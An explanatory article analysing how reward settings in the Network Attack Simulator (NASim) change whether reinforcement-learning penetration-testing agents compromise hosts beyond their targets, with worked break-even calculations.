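# Paying penetration-testing agents for sensitive hosts or for every host: reward design in the Network Attack Simulator (NASim)

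## What is NASim, and what does an agent do in it?

The Network Attack Simulator (NASim) is an open-source program in which software agents learn by trial and error to break into simplified models of computer networks. A host is any device on the network. In the standard task, an agent earns its reward by gaining full control of a few hosts designated as sensitive. The settings also allow a reward for every host. Does an agent rewarded this way learn to take over hosts that it doesn't need for the goal?

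### Penetration testing as a learning problem

A penetration test is an attack that a network's owner authorises to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes how a tester usually gathers information until they find a flaw, exploits it, and repeats the process with the access gained until they compromise the target. Administrators can then use the record of successful steps to make repairs. Schwartz tried to automate this work because it takes time and training, and skilled testers are scarce.

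The method Schwartz chose was reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number and may be negative. In a simulated attack the state covers which machines the agent controls and what each machine runs; the actions are scans and attacks. A policy is the rule that gives, for any state, the action to take (or a probability for each action). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

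G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Schwartz set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 90.

An episode is one complete attack, from a fresh start to its end, and agents need a great many episodes to learn. Schwartz's agents used Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the return it can expect from each action in each state and corrects that estimate after every step. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one because it might otherwise never find a better route. In two minutes of training on networks of 16 machines, the simplest of these agents completed more than 230,000 episodes. That is only possible in a fast simulator. Schwartz's ran at least 17,000 actions a second on a laptop, whereas a single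 scan between two virtual machines took a quarter of a second.

### Where NASim came from and what it leaves out

Schwartz wrote the first version of NASim for an honours thesis at the University of Queensland, supervised by Hanna Kurniawati. Both names appear on the 2019 citation in *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator’s documentation!*, and a public package followed in 2020. In the original, a single successful exploit was enough to take a machine. Schwartz added privilege escalation as a separate step in version 0.7, released in September 2020. The latest release, 0.12.0, dates from May 2023, and Schwartz (2020), in *Network Attack Simulator*, promises bug fixes but no further development. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt NASim to run on graphics processors in *NASimJax*, describe it as still the most widely adopted simulator of its kind.

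Schwartz deliberately kept NASim crude, leaving out switches, routers, port numbers and any software the attacker can't exploit. The agent only has to choose which action to take against which machine, and in what order. Simon and colleagues kept this framing when they rebuilt NASim. They list the timing of attacks, data theft, how an intruder keeps access over time, and any detection or response by a defender as omissions. Their list is a fair guide to what the whole NASim family leaves out.

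The lack of a defender matters most when considering whether an agent should break into hosts it doesn't need. On a real network, each additional break-in gives defenders another chance to discover the attacker. In NASim, the network changes only when the agent acts, so the only downside of breaking into an extra host is the actions it takes, unless the scenario's author has attached a penalty to that host. An author who cares about stealth can raise the cost of noisy actions, but the agent still runs no risk of being caught.

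### The network and the moves

A scenario is a file that describes one network and one attacker. Hosts are organized into small groups called subnets, and in Schwartz's model all machines in a subnet can communicate freely. Hosts are numbered from zero, so the address (3, 0) means the first host in subnet 3. Subnet 0 stands for the internet, where the attack begins. Traffic can pass between two subnets only if they are linked and the firewall, a list of the services allowed in each direction, permits it. A host can also have its own firewall that blocks particular services from particular machines.

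Each host runs two kinds of software, services and processes. Services communicate over the network, and the agent gets in from outside through them. Processes run on the machine itself and matter only once the agent has access to it. The agent can have user access, which is limited, or root access, which gives full control. Either level gives it a foothold from which it may be able to reach other hosts.

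NASim's *Actions* describes six types of action. Each action has a target, a cost and a probability of success, and the types differ mostly in where the agent must already be to use them.

| Move | Effect if it succeeds | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Service scan | Shows which services the target runs | A position that can reach the target |
| Operating-system scan | Shows the target's operating system | A position that can reach the target |
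| Exploit | Gives user or root access to the target | A position that can reach the target |
| Subnet scan | Discovers hosts connected to the target | A foothold on the target |
| Process scan | Shows which processes the target runs | A foothold on the target |
| Privilege escalation | Raises access on the target, normally to root | A foothold on the target |

An exploit can fail in more ways than any other action. The agent must have discovered the target and be able to reach it, the target must run the right service on the right operating system, and no firewall along the way may block that service. Even then, the exploit works only with some probability p. Each attempt incurs the exploit's cost c whether or not it works, and the agent may try again, so the average total cost of getting the exploit to work is c/p. In the example network in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*, one exploit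 costs 2 and works 60% of the time, while another costs 3 and always works. Against a host that is open to both, the second has the lower average cost, at 3 compared with about 3.3.

### What the agent sees, and when an episode ends

NASim has two observation modes. With full observability, the agent sees the entire state of the network after every step. NASim's tutorial labels this mode "easy" and recommends it mainly for checking that an algorithm works. With partial observability, the default, the agent starts without knowing where the hosts are, what they run or what they are worth, and each action reveals only information relevant to that action. A policy for this mode needs some form of memory, because a scan result appears only in the observation for that step. Simon and colleagues dealt with this by adding the accumulated history of observations to each new one.

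NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* acknowledges that even in the default mode, the agent's list of possible actions includes the address of every host, discovered or not, because standard neural networks need a list of fixed length. Within a single episode on an unfamiliar network, the agent has to break into a host to find out what the host is worth. Since version 0.9, any level of access reveals this value, so the agent can decide whether root access is worth the further effort. If it trains on a fixed scenario repeated thousands of times, it can also learn from earlier episodes which hosts are valuable.

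An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or the step limit. NASim's *Environment* defines the goal as compromising all the sensitive hosts, which means gaining root access on each of them. The episode stops as soon as the agent does this, a rule called goal termination below. The step limit is a maximum number of actions, ranging from 1,000 in the smallest supplied scenario to 30,000 in the largest. NASim's sample code for running an agent repeats the cycle of observation, action and reward until the agent reaches the goal or the limit. The agent has no action for ending the episode early, and it must collect any rewards from other hosts before it gains root access on the last sensitive one.

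### One episode of "tiny"

NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* gives the full definition of the smallest scenario, "tiny". It has three hosts, each in its own subnet. All three run the same operating system, one service and one process. The attacker has one exploit, which works with probability 0.8 and gives user access, and one privilege escalation, which always works and gives root. Every action costs 1. The sensitive hosts are (2, 0) and (3, 0), worth 100 each.

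Only subnet 1 has a link to the internet, so the attack has to start at (1, 0). Subnet 1 has links to both of the others, and on the map (2, 0) looks as close as (3, 0). But the firewall lets no service through from subnet 1 to subnet 2, and (2, 0) has its own firewall that refuses the service from (1, 0) as well. The way to (2, 0) therefore leads through (3, 0). If every exploit works at the first attempt, the shortest attack goes like this:

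| Step | Action | Result | Hosts compromised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit (1, 0) | User access to (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | Subnet scan from (1, 0) | Discovers (2, 0) and (3, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | Exploit (3, 0) | User access to (3, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | Escalate on (3, 0) | Root on the first sensitive host | 2 |
| 5 | Exploit (2, 0) from (3, 0) | User access to (2, 0) | 3 |
| 6 | Escalate on (2, 0) | Root on the second; the episode ends | 3 |

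*PenGym*, by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, also gives six steps as the optimum for this scenario. The exploit succeeds with probability 0.8, so each of the three break-ins takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the expected length is 6.75 steps. The agent never gets root on (1, 0) because user access is enough to attack other hosts from there, and getting root would take another action and earn no reward.

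Agents that have learned less take longer. An agent that picks randomly from the 18 available actions needs about 108 steps on average, according to NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios*. Nguyen and colleagues trained five agents in NASim, and all five reached the goal in every trial. They averaged 12.42 steps, and the researchers attributed the extra steps to one badly trained agent.

### On-path hosts, off-path hosts and the footprint

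Some compromises of ordinary hosts are necessary. In "tiny", for example, the host (1, 0) is not sensitive, but no attack can succeed without compromising it. A host is on-path if the agent has to compromise it on the lowest-cost route to all the sensitive hosts, and off-path if the agent can leave it alone. The footprint of an attack is the number of distinct hosts the agent has compromised, with either user or root access, by the end of the episode.

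The "tiny" scenario has no off-path host, so every successful attack on it has a footprint of exactly three hosts, whether the agent is random or perfect. The random agent used its hundred or so extra steps on scans, failed attempts and repeats, none of which could add a fourth host. Step count therefore does not measure footprint, and an experiment on "tiny" cannot show whether rewarding every host leads an agent to compromise more of them, however many episodes it runs.

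Schwartz's package page describes the aim of "tiny" as compromising every host with a non-zero value. That is correct for "tiny", because the sensitive hosts are the only ones with a value. It is no longer correct if ordinary hosts have a value too, because the episode ends once the agent has compromised every sensitive host, even if it hasn't compromised the other hosts with a value.

In larger networks, the agent can win without compromising every host. The example network in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* has five hosts: one in the internet-facing subnet, one sensitive server in its own subnet, and three user machines, one of them sensitive. Depending on the firewall, the agent may need one of the other two user machines as a way into their subnet. It never needs both, since it can reach the same places from either, so at least one is off-path. The proportion of off-path hosts is higher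 in Schwartz's thesis, where each of the three main test networks has 16 machines and an agent can win by compromising three.

NASim can calculate the minimum number of hosts that an attacker must pass through to reach all the targets, but the route with the fewest hosts does not always have the lowest total action cost, so identifying the off-path hosts takes some care. Schwartz's generated networks use exploits with success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose every action has a cost of 1, and one route to a target goes through a single host that can be compromised only by an exploit with a 0.2 chance of success, while another goes through two hosts that can each be compromised by an exploit with a 0.8 chance. The one-host route takes five attempts on average, and the two-host route takes two and a half, or three and a half actions with an extra subnet scan. An agent that earns nothing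 for ordinary hosts would do best to take the two-host route, so its footprint would be one host larger than the minimum even without a per-host reward.

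## How does NASim pay an agent, and how can it be made to pay for every host?

NASim gives the agent a reward after every action. Schwartz set out the rule in the 2018 thesis:

R(s′, a, s) = value(s′, s) − cost(a)

Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. The value term is the worth of any machine the agent newly compromised with this action, or 0 if there was none. The cost term depends on the action, and a scenario's author can use it to represent time, skill, money or noise.

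In Schwartz's experiments, a sensitive machine was worth 10, an ordinary machine was worth nothing, and each scan or exploit subtracted 1 from the reward. The agent therefore received 9 for breaking into a sensitive machine and −1 for any other action. Breaking into an ordinary machine gave the same reward as failing to break into it, even if that machine was the only way to reach a sensitive one. The return was the agent's only way to learn that such a foothold was useful, as the later reward of 9 gradually raised its estimates for the steps that led there.

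### Payment on root access, once per host

Schwartz separated user access from root access, so "compromised" can mean either. According to NASim's guide to custom scenarios, the agent receives a sensitive host's value when it gains root access. The guide gives the same condition for other hosts, though it uses the vaguer word "compromise" for them.

The steps needed to collect a host's value depend on the exploit. In the five-host example network in NASim's documentation, the FTP exploit has a cost of 1 and gives root access directly. The SSH and HTTP exploits give only user access, so the agent must also escalate its privileges, at a further cost of 1, before it can collect the value.

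As a result, an agent can be rewarded for fewer hosts than it has compromised. NASim's *HostVector*, the record the simulator keeps for each host, stores the host's value, whether the agent has compromised it, and the level of access as separate entries. An agent that enters an ordinary host with user access and moves on has compromised that host but receives no reward for it. A per-host reward in NASim is therefore a reward for root access on every host.

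NASim also rewards an agent only once per host. The thesis rule implies this, since it counts only newly compromised machines, and the scores of NASim's random agent confirm it for the later version. In "tiny", the six-step attack described above earns −1 for each of the four steps that don't give root access and 99 for each of the two that do, for a total of 194. By NASim's figures, the random agent averaged 108.02 steps and a reward of 91.98, which add up to exactly 200, the value of the two sensitive hosts. With 18 actions to choose from, the agent tried each one about six times per episode, so it must often have escalated again on a host it already controlled. If NASim had rewarded those repeats, the sum would have been higher than 200.

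NASim can also pay the agent for finding hosts. Simon and colleagues kept this payment in their version and wrote it out: a successful subnet scan earns a fixed bonus for each newly discovered host, minus the cost of the scan. Putting the two payments together gives the full rule:

reward = host value + (discovery value × number of hosts found for the first time) − cost

The agent receives a host's value only when it first gains root access to that host. It receives the discovery value for finding a host, whether or not it breaks into it. The discovery value can still encourage break-ins indirectly, because the agent can scan a subnet only from a host it has already compromised.

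### The settings that decide which hosts pay

A user can choose one of NASim's included scenarios, write a custom file, or have NASim generate a network from a few parameters. Custom files and generated networks differ in what earns the agent a reward by default.

Every custom file has a `sensitive_hosts` section, which gives the address and value of each target. The value must be zero or more. This list determines what the agent earns for these hosts and when the episode ends.

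In March 2021, Schwartz released version 0.8.0, which added an optional `value` for each host, as a user had suggested. The default is 0. Unlike the values in the sensitive list, this one can be negative. The guide gives the example of a honeypot, a decoy host meant to catch intruders. For a sensitive host, `value` must either be omitted or match the number in the sensitive list.

If the agent receives a host's value only when it gains root access, it can enter a honeypot with user access and attack other hosts from there without incurring the honeypot's negative value. On a real network, any login to a honeypot might raise the alarm.

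Before version 0.8.0, a custom scenario file could reward an agent for taking an ordinary host only if that host was on the sensitive list. Listing ordinary hosts as sensitive is still possible, but it changes the task. If every host is on the list, the agent has to take all of them to win, so no host is off-path and the footprint of every successful attack is the whole network. A test of whether rewards lead an agent to take hosts it doesn't need has to leave the sensitive list unchanged and reward the other hosts through the separate `value` setting.

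The change is small in the "tiny" scenario, whose file sets the value of the entry host, (1, 0), to 0. If an author changes this to 10, the agent can gain 9 by escalating to root there, which it had no reason to do before. The best attack then takes seven actions and earns 203 if every exploit works. The footprint is still three hosts, because the agent already had to enter (1, 0).

The generator has different defaults. NASim's *Scenario Generator* lists them as follows:

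| Setting | What it pays for | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `r_sensitive` | The target in the sensitive subnet | 10 |
| `r_user` | The target in a user subnet | 10 |
| `base_host_value` | Each host that is not a target | 1 |
| `host_discovery_value` | Each host found for the first time | 1 |

Each action subtracts 1 from the agent's reward by default. The command `nasim.generate(5, 3)`, which NASim's tutorial uses to create a network of five hosts and three services, produces a scenario that rewards the agent for every host. In a custom scenario file, only the sensitive hosts carry a reward unless the file assigns values to other hosts.

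The rewards for ordinary hosts can total more than those for sensitive hosts. Schwartz's generator puts two sensitive hosts in every network, whatever its size. In a 40-host network with the default values, those two give a total reward of 20 and the other 38 hosts give 38, before costs. Discovery rewards are added to these totals. Whether an ordinary host is worth taking depends on the cost of taking it, which the next section covers.

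The discovery reward is older than the optional host value. It existed by September 2020, when Schwartz corrected a calculation that had left it out. Version 0.7.4, from December 2020, fixed errors in how agents observed a host's value and discovery value, and version 0.9.0 changed when an agent learns a host's value. Schwartz's version history doesn't record when the generator began to reward agents for ordinary hosts.

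These differences make the phrase "NASim's default reward" ambiguous. Two researchers could both keep the default values and train agents on networks of the same size, but their agents would learn from different rewards if one researcher wrote a custom file and the other used the generator.

### Sensitive-host, per-host and mixed rewards

There are three basic ways to pay an agent for taking hosts. A sensitive-host reward pays only for the targets. A per-host reward pays the same amount for every host, and a mixed reward pays a large amount for each target and a smaller amount for every other host. The generator's defaults are a mixed reward with a discovery payment added. The examples below use these values:

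| Reward | Root access on a sensitive host | Root access on any other host |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-host | 100 | 0 |
| Per-host | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 100 | 10 |

In all three cases, each action costs 1 and discovering a host earns no reward. An author can produce these rewards in the generator by setting `r_sensitive` and `r_user` to the number in the middle column, `base_host_value` to the number in the right-hand column, and `host_discovery_value` to 0. In a custom file, the middle-column number goes in the sensitive list, and the right-hand number goes in the `value` setting of every other host.

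Only the ratios among the rewards and action costs affect which policy is best. Multiplying them all by ten also multiplies the total reward of every possible attack by ten, so the ranking of attacks stays the same. A reward of 10 per host is therefore informative only alongside the action cost of 1.

Under the per-host reward, sensitive hosts differ from other hosts only in that taking the last of them ends the episode. The agent receives 10 for that host, as for any other, and can't earn anything more. The mixed reward also includes a reward for ordinary hosts, but it gives the agent a much stronger reason to reach the sensitive ones.

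### Payment and winning can come apart

In the thesis, Schwartz described the attacker's goal under the reward rule as compromising all machines with positive value while keeping the number or cost of actions low. In 2018 only sensitive machines had a value, so this goal matched the test for winning. Ordinary hosts can now have a value too, so an episode can end before the agent has collected every available reward.

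The package page gives the goal as taking every host with a non-zero value, which includes honeypots with a negative value that an agent should avoid. A scenario author can also give a sensitive host a value of 0, so the agent has to take it to win but gets no reward for doing so.

The random agent's scores suggest that this mismatch affects real runs. In "tiny-gen", the generated counterpart of "tiny", the agent averaged 86.56 steps and a reward of 116.43, which add up to 202.99. The total would be 203 if the two targets gave 100 each, the third host gave 1, and the agent received 1 for each of the two hosts it had to discover.

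The average covers 100 runs, and all rewards and costs would be whole numbers, so the missing 0.01 corresponds to a single point in a single run. Most likely, the agent took both targets in one run before gaining root access on the third host. NASim would have counted that run as a complete success, although the agent had not collected the third host's non-zero value. In a version of the scenario with a randomly placed target, the sum is 202.96, which would correspond to four such runs.

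The difference is tiny here because the network has only three hosts and the extra one adds a reward of only 1. In a larger network, or with a larger reward for ordinary hosts, an agent could win quickly and still have a much lower total reward than one that took many ordinary hosts first. Comparing agents by total reward would therefore favor the one that took more hosts, even if both reach the goal equally often.

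### NASim's upper bound on the score

NASim's `get_score_upper_bound` function is meant to calculate the highest total reward possible in a scenario. According to NASim's documentation, it assumes that the agent takes the shortest path through the network, exploits one host in each subnet along the way, and exploits all the sensitive hosts. It also assumes that every action subtracts 1 from the reward and that the agent can attack each sensitive host from any connected subnet. Firewalls may block some of these attacks, so the real maximum may be lower.

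For "tiny", this gives three exploits and an upper bound of 200 − 3 = 197. The best possible attack earns 194, because it also needs one subnet scan and two privilege escalations, so the bound is valid but slightly high.

It can fail when ordinary hosts carry a reward. Suppose a network has the same layout as the five-host example, with an entry server, a sensitive server, and three user machines, one of them sensitive. No firewall blocks the agent, every action subtracts 1 from the total reward and always succeeds, and exploits give user access. The shortest attack takes six actions. The agent exploits the entry server, scans from it, and then exploits and escalates on each of the two sensitive hosts. Under the sensitive-host reward this earns 194, and the bound is again 197.

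Under the mixed reward, the agent can score higher than on the path NASim's bound assumes by gaining root access on all five hosts, as long as it leaves one of the targets until last. This full attack takes eleven actions: one scan, five exploits and five escalations. The agent receives 200 for the targets and 30 for the other hosts, so its total is 230 − 11 = 219. The assumed path would yield 197, or 207 with the reward for the entry server. The full attack also yields more under the per-host reward, with 50 − 11 = 39 compared with at most 30 − 3 = 27 for the assumed path.

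Let v be the payment for an ordinary host in the mixed reward. The full attack earns 200 + 3v − 11, and the assumed path earns at most 200 + v − 3, so the full attack exceeds the bound whenever v is greater than 4. At the generator's default of v = 1, taking extra hosts can't push the score above the bound, because each one requires at least one action and so earns nothing after action costs.

Schwartz already fixed the function for a similar reason in version 0.7.0, which changed it to include the reward for discovering hosts. Version 0.8.0 then let custom files reward agents for ordinary hosts, but the version history lists no corresponding change to the function after that, and the documentation still describes the path with the fewest hosts.

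An agent's score can also exceed the bound when NASim pays only for the targets, if actions cost less than 1. NASim accepts any cost of zero or more, but the bound assumes a cost of 1. If every action in "tiny" cost 0.1, the six-step attack would earn 199.4, which is above the bound of 197. Researchers who report an agent's score as a percentage of the maximum should therefore calculate the maximum for the payments and costs in use.

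A similar problem could arise during training. Simon and colleagues trained agents on many generated networks, where the total reward available varied with the number of sensitive hosts. They divided each reward by the number of sensitive hosts times the value of one such host, net of the cost of reaching it. Without this, they explain, a training method that selects the networks where the agent has most to learn would favour large networks simply because they offer more reward. Their correction works because the sensitive hosts, at 50 each, provide most of the reward. If every host carried a reward of 10, the total would depend mainly on how many hosts the agent could reach, and dividing by the number of sensitive hosts would leave much of the bias in place.

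## When does a per-host payment make an unneeded host worth taking?

An agent that maximizes its return will take an off-path host if the payment exceeds what the agent loses by taking it. The agent always incurs the cost of the actions needed to take the host. If it discounts later rewards, it also loses part of the return still to come, because the detour delays it. The break-even payment equals the sum of these losses. The figures below follow from NASim's reward rule and describe the best possible policy, which a trained agent may not find.

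### Action costs alone

Without discounting (γ = 1), only the action costs matter, including those of failed attempts. If root access on an off-path host takes an exploit and then an escalation, the break-even payment is

v* = (exploit cost / exploit probability) + (escalation cost / escalation probability)

In NASim's five-host example network, the targets are (2, 0) and (3, 2), worth 1,000 each. Suppose one of the other user machines is off-path, only the SSH exploit works on it, and the agent already knows which services it runs. The exploit costs 2 and succeeds 60% of the time. Privilege escalation costs 1 and always succeeds. The break-even payment is 2/0.6 + 1, or about 4.3. The targets' value doesn't affect this figure, because the agent collects the same 2,000 with or without the detour.

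Failed attempts don't change the calculation, because the next attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success. If the host was worth one attempt, it is worth trying until the exploit works.

The break-even payment depends heavily on the host's software. If the machine were open to the FTP exploit, which costs 1, works 90% of the time and gives root directly, a payment of just over 1.1 would be enough. Having to scan first raises the break-even payment. In this network a service scan costs 1, an operating-system scan 2 and a process scan 1, so an agent that needed all three before it could take the SSH machine would break even at about 8.3. An agent that has trained on the same fixed network thousands of times can skip the scans, so its break-even payment is lower than that of an agent attacking an unfamiliar network.

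On unfamiliar networks, some scans are also wasted. Simon and colleagues' generator can produce hosts with no exploitable software. If only half the hosts an agent scans are vulnerable, the payment for each host it takes has to cover two scans.

Networks usually contain a mix of easy and difficult hosts. NASim's *Scenario Generation Explanation* describes a "mixed" option that gives each exploit a success probability of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. If every action costs 1 and escalation always works, the break-even payments are about 4.3, 2.7 and 2.1. A payment of 3 would therefore make it profitable to take hosts open to either of the two more reliable exploits, but not hosts open only to the least reliable one.

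As the payment rises, the number of hosts the best policy takes grows in jumps. The number stays the same until the payment exceeds the lowest break-even point of any type of off-path host. Every reachable host of that type then becomes worth taking at once. An experiment that compared one small payment with no payment could easily miss this effect. It would need to try several payments, above and below the calculated thresholds.

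### The price of delay

With discounting, a detour also postpones everything the agent would have earned afterwards. Let T be the return from going straight for the goal. Suppose the detour takes k steps, with costs c₁ to cₖ, and the payment v arrives on the last of them. The detour raises the return if

γᵏ⁻¹v > (c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ) + (1 − γᵏ)T

The left side is the payment, slightly reduced because it comes at the end of the detour. On the right, the first term is the cost of the actions and the second is the loss from delay.

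In the five-host example, suppose the agent already has user access on the last target and needs only one more action, the escalation that will earn 1,000 − 1 = 999. The length of the detour is now random, because the SSH exploit can fail. If E is the expected return from starting the detour, then

E = −2 + γ[0.6(v − 1 + γT) + 0.4E]

Each attempt subtracts 2 from the agent's reward. With probability 0.6 the agent can then escalate its privileges, collect the payment v and return to the target. Otherwise it is back where it started. With γ = 0.99, setting E equal to T = 999 gives a break-even payment of about 31.2.

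Most of that comes from delay. The detour takes 2.67 steps on average, and postponing 999 for that long loses about 26.4. The actions account for only 4.3, as before, and the rest makes up for the payment itself arriving late. So once the agent discounts, making the targets very valuable discourages detours, even though the agent reaches the targets either way.

The break-even payment depends on the discount factor γ, which is not a property of the network. Researchers choose γ partly to make training work well, and Simon and colleagues tried 0.975, 0.99 and 0.995. In the five-host example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 lowers the break-even payment from 31.2 to 17.7. An agent paid 20 per ordinary host should therefore leave the SSH machine alone when γ is 0.99 and take it when γ is 0.995. Two studies with the same network and rewards could find different footprints because they used different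 values of γ.

The same calculation for other cases shows how widely the threshold varies:

| Network and target value | What the payment would buy | Break-even without discounting | Break-even with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hosts, targets worth 1,000 | Root on the entry host, where the agent already has user access | 1 | 11.0 |
| Same | An off-path host open to the FTP exploit | 1.1 | 12.2 |
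| Same | An off-path host open only to the SSH exploit | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Same | The SSH host, if it needs all three scans first | 8.3 | 66.4 |
| "Tiny", targets worth 100 | Root on (1, 0), where the agent already has user access | 1 | 2.0 |
| Simon and colleagues' costs, targets worth 50 | An off-path host, if every action succeeds | 6 | 6.5 |

The discounted figures assume that one action remains before the agent takes the last target. They use γ = 0.99, except in the last row, which uses the 0.995 that Simon and colleagues chose for most of their agents. In their networks, exploits and escalations cost 3 each and a scan costs 1. They chose that ratio to discourage agents from attacking before gathering information, but it also raises the cost of every extra host. They list no payment for ordinary hosts, so the last row shows what such a payment would have to exceed. Delay adds only half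 a point in that row because the targets are worth much less. One of their Q-learning agents used γ = 0.975, which would raise the figure to about 8.5.

### More access before more hosts

A per-host reward can change an agent's behavior even when the agent compromises the same hosts. An agent rewarded only for targets passes through ordinary hosts with user access, but a per-host reward gives it a reason to escalate its privileges on them.

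In NASim's "tiny" scenario, every host is on the path to the sensitive hosts, so a payment can only make the agent escalate privileges on a host it already has to compromise. Escalating on (1, 0) reduces the agent's reward by 1. If the agent does this just before the final escalation, it also delays a reward of 99 by one step, which loses another 0.99 through discounting. The break-even payment is therefore 1.99.

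In the five-host network, a per-host payment could lead the agent to escalate its access on a host it has already compromised or to detour to one it doesn't need. The HTTP exploit on the entry host, (1, 0), gives the agent only user access. At γ = 0.99, a payment of 20 makes escalating there worthwhile but does not justify a detour to the SSH machine. If the agent already had user access on all the ordinary user machines, as it does on the entry host, the payment would increase its reward per episode without leading it to compromise more hosts. A researcher who counted only hosts with root access would see an increase and might mistake it for a wider attack.

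The same arithmetic applies to an off-path host that the agent has already entered, perhaps by a random action during training. The agent has already incurred the cost of the exploit and only the cost of escalation remains, so it could sensibly finish taking the host even though it should not have entered it.

### NASim's generator at its default settings

Exploits and escalations in networks from NASim's generator always succeed unless the user sets other probabilities. At the default values, taking an ordinary host with an exploit and an escalation therefore earns 1 and costs 2, so the payment is too small to encourage it. If an exploit gives root directly, or if the agent already has user access, the payment equals the cost. Without discounting, taking the host and skipping it are then equally good, and the agent may learn either. With discounting, taking the host is worse if the return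 from later actions is positive, because it delays that return.

With targets worth 10 and γ = 0.99, the break-even payment for a host that requires an exploit and an escalation is about 2.2. Raising the base host value from 1 to 3, a small change relative to the target value, would make every such off-path host worth taking.

The discovery payment, also 1 per host, can make an unneeded host worth taking even at the default values, because the agent can collect it with only user access. An exploit and a subnet scan together cost 2, so taking an off-path host yields a net gain if the scan reveals at least three new hosts.

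Larger generated networks offer such opportunities. The generator arranges the user machines in a tree of subnets, with up to five hosts in each. Suppose the tree splits into two branches, the target is in one, and the first subnet of the other leads to two full subnets. Breaking into a host in that first subnet and scanning from there subtracts 2 from the agent's reward and adds 10, so the agent gains 8 from a part of the network unrelated to its goal.

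One scan from a taken host collects the whole discovery payment available from its subnet, so taking a second host there would earn no more of it. The best policy would take one host in each subnet that leads to enough undiscovered machines and skip the subnet's other hosts. A per-host payment above break-even would make those other hosts worth taking too.

Simon and colleagues also paid 1 for each host discovered, which they describe as a mild incentive to explore. It is mild relative to their action costs. An exploit and a scan together cost 4, so an agent that takes a host only to scan from it must discover at least five new hosts to profit. Their networks average between 2.3 and 2.6 hosts per subnet, so the scan would usually have to reveal at least two new subnets.

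### When the detours happen

The episode ends when the agent takes the last target, so the agent has to collect any other payments before then. Without discounting, it doesn't matter when it collects them before that point. With discounting, it's usually better to take the valuable targets first and leave unneeded hosts with small payments until only one target remains.

In the five-host example, suppose the agent has user access on both targets and needs one escalation for each. A detour to the SSH machine at this point would delay both payments, and the break-even payment per ordinary host is about 57.7. After the first escalation, the detour would delay only one payment, and the break-even falls to 31.2. An agent paid 40 per ordinary host should therefore take the first target, then the SSH machine, even though it is one action from winning, and then the second target.

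The detour can come before the last step. In "tiny", it is slightly better to escalate on (1, 0) between taking the first target and starting on the second, because the remaining return is a little lower then. More generally, we should expect extra compromises to cluster between the last two targets.

A trained agent may not show this pattern clearly. In the five-host example, with a per-host payment of 40, the detour adds only about 8.7 to a return of 999. A learning algorithm has to estimate returns to within 1% to detect this difference, and random exploit failures add noise to every estimate. Detours far above break-even should be easier to learn.

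### Equal pay for targets and other hosts

A pure per-host reward gives the agent less reason to skip an unneeded host, because delaying the last target hardly matters when it is worth no more than any other host. Suppose every host in the five-host network, including the targets, earned the same payment and the action costs stayed the same. At γ = 0.99, the break-even payment for the SSH machine would be about 4.5, compared with 31.2 when the targets are worth 1,000.

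The agent then has no reason to take targets early. The best order depends on the time and action cost needed to take each host, and a target that is difficult to reach will come late. The agent still wins, but it always leaves one target until it has taken every other host worth taking, because taking that target ends the episode.

An agent may need another reason to win if the last target's reward is less than the cost of reaching it. Stopping further losses can be that reason, because every ordinary action has a cost in the supplied NASim settings described here and winning ends the episode. The exception is the mode where the agent builds an action from separate parameters. If those parameters describe an exploit that doesn't exist, NASim treats the choice as doing nothing, with a cost of 0. An agent in that mode could stop before the last target and wait without losing any more reward.

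A per-host payment can also change the route to a target. Suppose one route passes through a single host and another through two, and every action costs 1 and succeeds. The longer route needs an extra exploit, an extra subnet scan and an escalation to collect the additional payment, so without discounting it is worthwhile if the payment exceeds 3. But a dead-end host that needs one exploit and one escalation is worth taking if the payment exceeds 2, so the agent would often take hosts on both routes. It may be hard to tell from the record of an attack whether the agent chose a longer route or made side trips to extra hosts.

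### If the episode did not end at the goal

NASim reports separately whether the agent has reached the goal and whether it has reached the step limit, so a researcher could ignore the first signal and let the attack continue until the second. The agent would no longer have to choose between taking extra hosts and reaching the goal quickly, because it could take both targets and then attack the rest of the network.

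This would lower the threshold considerably, because once the agent has both targets in the five-host network, no large payment is left to delay. If it can then wait without penalty, the SSH machine becomes worth taking at a payment of about 4.4, even with γ = 0.99. If it has to keep acting and the lowest action cost is 1, the threshold falls to about 1.7. The agent would lose 1 on each step anyway, so only the extra 1 for each exploit attempt counts against taking the machine.

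Goal termination therefore prevents detours when the payment is between these thresholds and 31.2. Above 31.2, the agent takes the unneeded hosts with or without this rule, which only makes it take them before it completes the goal.

The step limit also discourages detours, but usually only weakly. An agent that puts off the last target risks running out of steps and losing the target's value. However, NASim's supplied scenarios allow at least 1,000 steps, and the detour to the SSH machine takes fewer than three on average, so a capable agent has plenty of time for both. The generator sets no limit unless the user asks for one.

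### Why an added payment can change the best policy

An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end, so researchers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out what form these rewards must take to guarantee that the optimal policy doesn't change. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't have this form.

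The safe form starts with a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential Φ and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower Φ. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is 0 at the end of every episode, the total added reward depends only on the starting state, so no choice of actions can increase it.

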